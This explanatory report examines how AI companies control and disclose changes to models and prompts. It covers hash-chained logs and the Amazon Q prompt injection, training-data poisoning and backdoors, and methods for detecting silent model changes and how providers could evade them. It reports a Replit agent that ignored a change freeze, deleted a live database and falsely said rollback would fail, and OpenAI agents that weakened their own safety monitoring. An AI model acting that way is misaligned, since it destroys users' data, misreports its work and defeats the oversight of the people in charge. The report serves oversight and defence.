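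People who can edit the log can erase their own names from it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, therefore call for tamper-proof logs as well as access controls. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if anybody alters a single letter. Changing entry 40 changes the fingerprint of every later entry. Anyone who holds a recent fingerprint can then detect the change, so the company should send copies to somebody who cannot edit the log. The method does not reveal a change that the software never recorded.

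### Employees who mean well

These controls work best against employees who are trying to help, because such people rarely try to get around them. A second approver can point out what they have missed. Kletz compared ICI's checks on modifications with the clearance certificates that plants require before maintenance work. Every company took it seriously when someone ignored a certificate, and he wanted the approval of modifications to be treated with the same respect.

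Kletz warned that all procedures lapse after a while if nobody checks that people follow them. An AI company can test its controls. Every few months, a manager could ask an engineer to try to add a harmless sentence to a test copy of the prompt without approval, using an ordinary employee's permissions. If the sentence gets through, the company can fix the gap before anyone makes a harmful edit.

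A second approver is less useful if they share the first person's mistaken assumption or do not read the change. Reviewers who already face more AI-written code than they can read may approve a one-line prompt edit in seconds. A company might reasonably send prompt edits to a separate, shorter queue because one line can affect every conversation.

### Outsiders with a stolen or over-broad credential

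In July 2025 a hacker who didn't work for Amazon got a harmful instruction into Amazon Q, an AI assistant that programmers add to a popular code editor as an extension. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) gives the hacker's account of submitting a proposed change to the extension's public code on 13 July, then being handed "admin credentials on a silver platter", and adding a prompt meant to make the assistant wipe data. Amazon released the altered extension to the public on 17 July as version 1.84.0. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, though many may never have had that version.

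Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, explained the incident in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The program that assembled the extension had a token, a kind of password that one program uses to identify itself to another. The token had more permissions than it should have, and the intruder used it to add the code, which then went into a release automatically. A syntax error, a mistake in how the code was written, stopped it from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version.

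A token with read-only access to the code would have stopped the intruder at the start. Requiring a person to approve the contents of every release might also have stopped the intruder, because the automatic process released the code without anyone having to look at it. A short-lived token would have helped only if it had expired before the intruder used it. A log would have shown which program's token was used, but not who had stolen it.

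Amazon's customers were safe mainly because the hacker had made a mistake. The case also shows that a company that carefully checks every employee's access can still easily overlook a program's token with as much access as a senior engineer. Companies should give each token an owner and review its permissions as they would an employee's.

Some outsiders can change a model's behaviour without any credential. Banerjee and Aarne describe how Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, from which the Chinese company DeepSeek collected training data for its R1 model. Training on this text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. They also cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase. Restricting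 who may edit the model does not prevent this kind of attack, because the company's authorized staff gather the poisoned text. Those staff need to filter the data and record where it came from.

### AI agents with an engineer's permissions

An AI agent may make an unauthorized change while trying to complete its assigned task. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run programs from ordinary-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

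When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and ignored instructions to wait for human approval. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true. The agent's permissions explain more, since the freeze was only an instruction and the agent could still delete the database.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, agreed that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from those that customers rely on, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. He also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Both measures are better than a more strongly worded instruction because they remove the agent's ability to make such changes.

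The cause of a December 2025 AWS outage is in dispute. GeekWire summarizes a Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. An unnamed senior employee called this and another incident "small but entirely foreseeable".

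Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said that only a service for tracking cloud costs had failed, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the report of a second outage at AWS entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of the company.

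In defending itself, Amazon conceded that the permissions were too broad, and it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Before that, the AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and needed no second approval, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment. But few engineers would delete a whole live environment to fix one fault, and companies often rely on that restraint when they give staff broad permissions. An agent using an engineer's login has the same permissions but may not show the same restraint, so it should have its own account with only the permissions its task requires.

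An agent that runs a command every five seconds runs 720 an hour, and a person who had to approve them all would soon stop reading them. If only five of the 720 could delete data, send messages or alter a live system, the company could ask for approval of those five and let the rest run without it. Someone other than the engineer who started the agent should give that approval.

The log should name the agent as well as the engineer. If an agent works overnight under an engineer's login, the log will attribute its changes to someone who was asleep, and the company will have no record that the agent made them.

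In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's account should therefore have no permission to change the software that monitors it or the log of its work. A company that gives an agent an engineer's full permissions will often let it change both.

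### Owners and executives

If a company's rules let the chief executive approve a prompt edit alone, an edit made on the chief executive's orders is authorized, whatever instructions it contains. Even where the rules require two signatures, an owner can often change the rules or replace whoever refuses to sign.

Some people suspected Musk of the May edit because he had made similar claims about South Africa. There is no public evidence that he ordered it, and xAI said the edit broke company policy. According to VentureBeat, when a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, it answered that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok's answer is not evidence about who made the edit, but an owner does seldom need to get around access controls.

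Flixborough is a poor guide to access controls for the same reason. Its managers had the authority to order the bypass, so a lock on the workshop door or a log of every job would not have stopped them. ICI's cases are more relevant because one person could alter a valve or a switch without telling anyone. In one case, somebody closed a drain valve on a pump that was ready for maintenance, and corrosive liquid hit a fitter in the eyes. ICI's newsletter pointed out that a lock would have prevented it.

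Some researchers fear that a few leaders of an AI company could secretly change its models to serve them. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), identified hard-to-detect "secret loyalties" as one thing that could help a small group seize power. A model with a secret loyalty works for one person or group while appearing to serve everybody. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a possible scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's newest system. With no one overseeing them, they begin using it to gain power, for instance by having it write persuasive messages and plan complex schemes.

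The argument depends heavily on the number of people involved. A traditional coup needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse. If each of k people refuses with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

If each person independently has a 20% chance of refusing (r = 0.2), the chance that at least one refuses is about 89% for ten people but only 36% for two. Real refusals are not independent, since people who work for the same boss may all be afraid of losing their jobs, or may encourage one another to resist. But a refusal is still generally less likely when fewer people are involved. As agents take over engineers' work, fewer people have to agree to a harmful change, and a rule requiring two approvals may leave only two people who could stop it.

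Testing a finished model may not reveal what these people have done. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models of three sizes to have secret loyalties. They then tried a range of black-box audits, which examine a model's answers without looking inside it, and gave the auditors five levels of information and access. The auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but still missed most of the loyalties. Monitoring the training data did reliably identify the poisoned examples.

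This is a good reason to control and record who adds training data, though an executive who wants a loyal model could order staff to ignore the monitoring results. The public cases may make such changes look easier to catch than they are. People noticed the May edit because Grok brought up South Africa in replies about baseball. If the edit had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

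Banerjee and Aarne propose several layers of defence. Companies would secure the systems on which they train and run models, keep auditable records of their training data, test finished models for hidden behaviour, and monitor them in use to block harmful actions. The US government would set voluntary security standards and have teams from its intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems. Private security firms would try to poison the models.

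Tests by outsiders are the most useful of these against an executive, because the executive cannot order outsiders to stop looking. But they also give power to a government, which might want a loyal model of its own. A company can take a smaller step by sending its log of changes to a board member or an auditor whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone. The owner could still order a bad edit, but hiding it would be harder.

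### Urgent repairs at night

Tight access can also delay a repair that protects people. In the earlier painkiller example, about 40 parents an hour asked for a dose and nine in ten got a dangerous answer. If the engineer on duty has to wait 50 minutes for a second person to wake up and approve the patch, the delay costs

40 × 5/6 hour × 0.9 = 30 dangerous answers.

Someone who puts up with this once may share a password the next time, which would make the control useless against thieves as well.

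Break-glass access removes the wait, but it gives the same freedom to a dishonest engineer or a thief with that engineer's login. The person who edited Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. could have used it too. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which changes one person may make alone:

| Emergency change | Who may make it at night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the chatbot's replies or one of its tools | One engineer | It stops further harm, though some users lose a service they may need |
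| Restore the last approved prompt | One engineer | Reviewers have already approved the text |
| Block one more kind of reply | One engineer, after a short test | It can refuse harmless requests but cannot add new claims |
| Add new text to the prompt | Two people | One sentence can change every answer |
| Loosen a safety filter | Two people, one of them from the safety team | It removes protection from every user |
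| Change the log or the alerts | Nobody on the night shift | It could hide any of the other changes |

Under these rules, one engineer could have stopped Grok from replying within minutes on 14 May 2025, but no one acting alone could have added the instruction. The engineer in the painkiller example could install the patch at once, because it only blocks replies. Restoring an old prompt can still bring back a fault that a later version fixed, and a malicious engineer could still switch off a service to do damage. But such harm is usually easier to notice and reverse than a secret instruction.

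Break-glass access is of little use when the repair itself needs new text, because that still takes two people. A week has 168 hours, so one person on duty at all times requires at least

168 / 40 = 4.2

full-time employees, or five in practice, before holidays and sickness. A large AI company can easily afford a second person on every shift. A small one could pay somebody to stay on call at home and answer within ten minutes, which in the painkiller example would mean six dangerous answers instead of 30.

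Someone also has to read the alerts. If engineers use the emergency route twice a day because ordinary approval is slow, managers will stop reading them, and a dishonest use will look like the rest. The company should speed up ordinary approval before that happens. It should also rehearse the emergency route at night with the normal login system switched off, since the fault that needs urgent repair may also have disabled that system.

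## Whether outsiders can check what was changed

Internal controls do little to restrain the people who run a company, so outsiders have to do some of the checking. Users noticed both edits to Grok that xAI blamed on its own staff, but finding out what a company altered, or noticing a change with subtle effects, is much harder. Outsiders can read the prompts that companies publish, run their own tests, or rely on the reports that some laws now require.

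### xAI's public prompts

After the May 2025 edit, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, as it had promised. The collection covers Grok 4, Grok 3, a feature that explains posts on X, and the account that replies to posts there, according to *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI also published the text it inserts for customers who use Grok through its API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model.

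The collection proved incomplete within two months. xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July on a line about offending "people who are politically correct", but that line had never appeared in the published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The prompts did include a separate line about "politically incorrect" claims, so anyone relying on them would have found one possible cause but missed the one xAI identified.

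xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested having software do it whenever a new prompt went live. That would help when an engineer forgets to post an edit. But the July text came from code that added old instructions to the prompt, so the software would have to copy the finished prompt, after all such code had run.

xAI could publish quickly when it wanted to. By 15 July it had posted its fix for Grok 4's "MechaHitler" surname. Willison could quote the new wording and even a later addition of three words.

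By the middle of 2026, xAI seems to have stopped updating its published prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, dates the last update to December 2025, though it still describes xAI as releasing prompts regularly. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on an open-source project tracker, also showed no change for about six months. xAI probably changed at least one live prompt in that time, since it had edited them several times in two weeks of July 2025. But an outsider can't tell from an old file whether the prompt has stayed the same or the company has stopped posting changes.

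### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. By June 2026 the log covered 13 models, with one to four entries each. The other seven companies in the institute's index, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published no system prompts for the models it assessed.

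Such a log is useful to outsiders. Willison (2026) turned Anthropic's page into a set of files that show what changed between versions, and used them to compare the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems. xAI had also published its prompts, but had posted nothing new for about four months by then.

The log is still incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, including all those with web search on. The published text also leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The log deals with the chat apps, so readers would not have learned from it about the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026.

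Asking a chatbot for its prompt is an unreliable way to check its instructions. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display fault. Another user did get the model to produce a prompt, but it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching. Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

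### What a published prompt leaves out

Even a complete and current prompt does not reveal a stricter safety filter, a retrained model or a new routing rule. In October 2026 Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A user could not tell from Grok's prompt which company's model had answered.

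A company could also post one text and run another. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a way to rule out this kind of substitution at nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and found none. Most of the companies publish detailed safety tests, but no outsider can confirm that the model now answering requests is the one the company tested.

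Model names make changes harder for outsiders to check. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored each company on how well it discloses changes. The average was 44% of the available points. OpenAI got 23 out of 37, xAI 15 and Meta 8. One person did the scoring, so a gap of a point or two means little. The finding that no company offers verification is better supported, because the researchers searched current and archived documents for a counterexample.

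An unannounced change can invalidate an outsider's earlier work. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The audit took 248,400 requests over 13 months. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name through the same channel a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and they missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check.

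The direction of the bias persisted in every model, so the old audit still had some use as a warning. But New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and the supplier of the underlying model can change it the day after the audit.

In principle, a company could attach to each answer a mathematical proof that it came from a particular model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model, far too slow for a chatbot. Faster methods exist, but they need the company's cooperation.

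### How to test for an unannounced change

Outsiders can instead ask a model the same question at different times and compare the answers. One changed answer proves little, because chatbots generate their words partly at random. The tester has to compare how often each answer occurs from one time to the next.

Early checks for model changes were expensive. One project ran a standard set of test questions on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared two samples of full answers by counting how many characters or words differ at matching positions. If answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date, the model has probably changed. *You've Changed* (2025) compared statistical features of the text in a similar way.

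Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Some companies will return the probabilities that a model gave to its most likely next tokens, as well as the token it chose. These come as natural logarithms, so a probability of 60% appears as −0.51. They carry more information than the chosen token, but they wobble slightly from one request to the next, because the servers process different requests together and use different chips. The test therefore has to separate a real change from the wobble:

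1. Send the message "x" ten times, ask for one token each time, and record the log probabilities.
2. Do the same again later.
3. For each token, average the ten values from each date. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value in that list.
4. Calculate the average gap between the two dates.
5. Mix all 20 responses together, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times.

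The gap in step 4 is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates and n is the number of tokens. If the model has not changed, the dates are meaningless labels, and shuffling them should often produce a gap as large as S. The share of shuffles that do so is the p-value. A very small p-value means that chance is a poor explanation.

Here is an invented example with one token and only three responses per date:

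before: −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 (average −0.51)

after: −0.70, −0.71, −0.72 (average −0.71).

S is 0.20, which corresponds to a fall in probability from 60% to 49%. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a gap of 0.20, so p is 2/20, or 10%. That is too high to be convincing, even though the two groups don't overlap. With ten responses per date there are 184,756 ways to split them, and two groups that don't overlap give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

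### What the tests have found

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. They measured how often each test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The rate was 91.5% for their new test, 67% for comparing full answers and 88% for comparing results on 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost 14 cents a year with the new test, $146 with full answers and $332 with the algebra questions. The new test could often detect a single step of extra training, but it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights very little.

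They then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as offered by one provider) every hour for over four months. At this scale an ordinary 5% threshold is useless, since it would produce

189 × 24 × 0.05 ≈ 227

false alarms a day. They flagged a change only if the gap was large and far outside that endpoint's usual range. This left 37 suspected changes, one of them to Grok 4. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and two others declined to give details. So most of the 37 are probably real, but few outsiders will ever know what they were.

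In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. Their method doesn't need them. It uses messages to which a model has two almost equally likely replies. Even at temperature zero, the model may give either reply, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. To find these messages, the researchers send many one-token messages three times each and keep those that get different replies. On most of the services they tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.

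After that, each check takes 15 requests, three for each of five messages. Using several messages matters because an unchanged model with an exact tie gives the same reply three times in a row a quarter of the time, but does so on all five messages only about once in 1,000 checks. The method scored 90% on altered models and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that also used only the model's replies scored 88% and cost $67 a year.

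Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight of them. The provider Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

### How the tests fail

The researchers found no suitable message for about a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched, and they could not see the first token at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Both tests signal a change without identifying its cause, so new chips, a safety repair and a malicious edit can look alike.

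A provider can also change the model for only some requests. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, treat this as a way to evade detection. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that 15 test requests all miss it is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

A single odd reply among the 15 might be mistaken for noise. A dishonest provider could also recognize the message "x" and keep an old model running to answer it, so Zhu and colleagues want test messages that look like ordinary traffic. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for some models on one service, which ruled out the one-token test there, though it may have had reasons other than blocking such tests.

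The largest gap is that these tests use the API, while most people use an app with its own prompt and filters. Roughly, outsiders can see this much:

| What the company changes | Does a published prompt reveal it? | Does a short API test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The app's system prompt | Yes, if the company posts the full text promptly | No, because the API does not use that prompt |
| Model weights | No | Usually, if the API uses the same weights |
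| Safety filters | No | Rarely, because a harmless "x" does not trigger them |
| Routing | No | Only if it affects the test requests |
| Text-generating software | No | Often |

Hourly API tests would have missed the May 2025 edit because it affected Grok's replies on X. Comparing those replies from day to day could have caught it, but ordinary users had already noticed by then. Statistical tests are more useful for a change that makes a chatbot slightly worse at everything, because no single user can distinguish that from bad luck.

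Testers also face legal uncertainty. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage outside tests.

### What the law requires after harm

The laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, focus on much more serious harm than Grok's posts. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". According to the Future of Life Institute, this means one of four events:

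- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four events but sets a shorter deadline:

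| Rules | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it happened | 24 hours, on the same condition |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The shorter end of that range |

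The voluntary EU code helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for them began in August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. After a serious incident, signatories must describe what happened, the harm, the cause and the repairs. They must update the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved, send a final report within 60 days of its resolution, and keep the records for at least five years.

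Signatories to the code must also document each model before anything goes wrong, in a report that includes the system prompt. Readers can compare that prompt with the model's later behaviour, but a prompt can change several times in a week. Abraham and Bucknall point out that AI rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or test again.

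The May 2025 Grok edit came before the EU and California rules applied, and it would not have met California's definition anyway. The edit was unauthorized, but it changed the prompt, and the law covers only changes to the weights that kill or injure someone. New York's definition would also exclude it. Under the EU code, the edit would count only if regulators considered a few hours of replies about "white genocide" a serious incident, which is doubtful because public accounts mention no injury or damage.

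OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users would also be hard to fit into the American definitions, because flattery involves neither theft of a model nor loss of control over one. The AI agents that weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring are closer to the fourth event, but they would qualify only if they used deception and revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. So for most of the faulty changes described so far, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

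### Secrecy, attackers and quick repairs

There are reasonable objections to making companies publish every change immediately. If a company announces that its filter now blocks a particular way of asking for a nerve agent recipe, readers learn that the wording worked before the change and may still work on a rival's model. A duty to publish could also delay or discourage repairs. The engineer with the painkiller patch at 2 a.m. should not have to wait for lawyers to approve a public notice, and a manager might leave a minor fault unfixed to avoid disclosing it.

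xAI's July 2025 edits show that a company can repair a prompt and publish the new text within days. They are weak evidence on the first objection, though, because lines about Grok's surname and opinions are of no use to an attacker.

A delayed record would deal with much of this. When a company changes a prompt, it can immediately publish a fingerprint of the new text, calculated like those in a tamper-proof log:

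fingerprint = H(prompt, random number).

The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the prompt, and the random number stops people from checking guesses. A month later, the company publishes the prompt and the number. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the company has not rewritten the text since. A match does not prove that the live chatbot used that text. But if the same model is still available through an API, a researcher could run it with the published prompt and compare its answers with ones that users saved at the time.

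Some details, such as exact filter rules, may stay dangerous for longer than a month. A company could give those to a regulator in confidence. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that state legislators and the governor can see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing a summary in 2027. Under confidentiality, the public has to trust officials to understand what they receive, which may not be much. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so a company could meet the requirements without quoting the line it changed.

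Reporting need not delay a repair if the report is due afterwards, as it is under the NRC's one-hour rule for nuclear plants. An AI company could automatically log an emergency edit when it goes live and add the explanation the next day.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or fresh testing: a change in what the model can do, a measurable shift in its behaviour, and a change to a component. The third would be the most useful for hurried edits, because the company can tell that it has added a line without having to predict the line's effect. It would have covered xAI's July update as soon as it went live. Unauthorized edits are harder to cover, since the company can't report a change it has not found. Outside testers may find it first, so Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. Under SB 53, even firms that evaluate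 models get no protection from retaliation if they report a danger, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.
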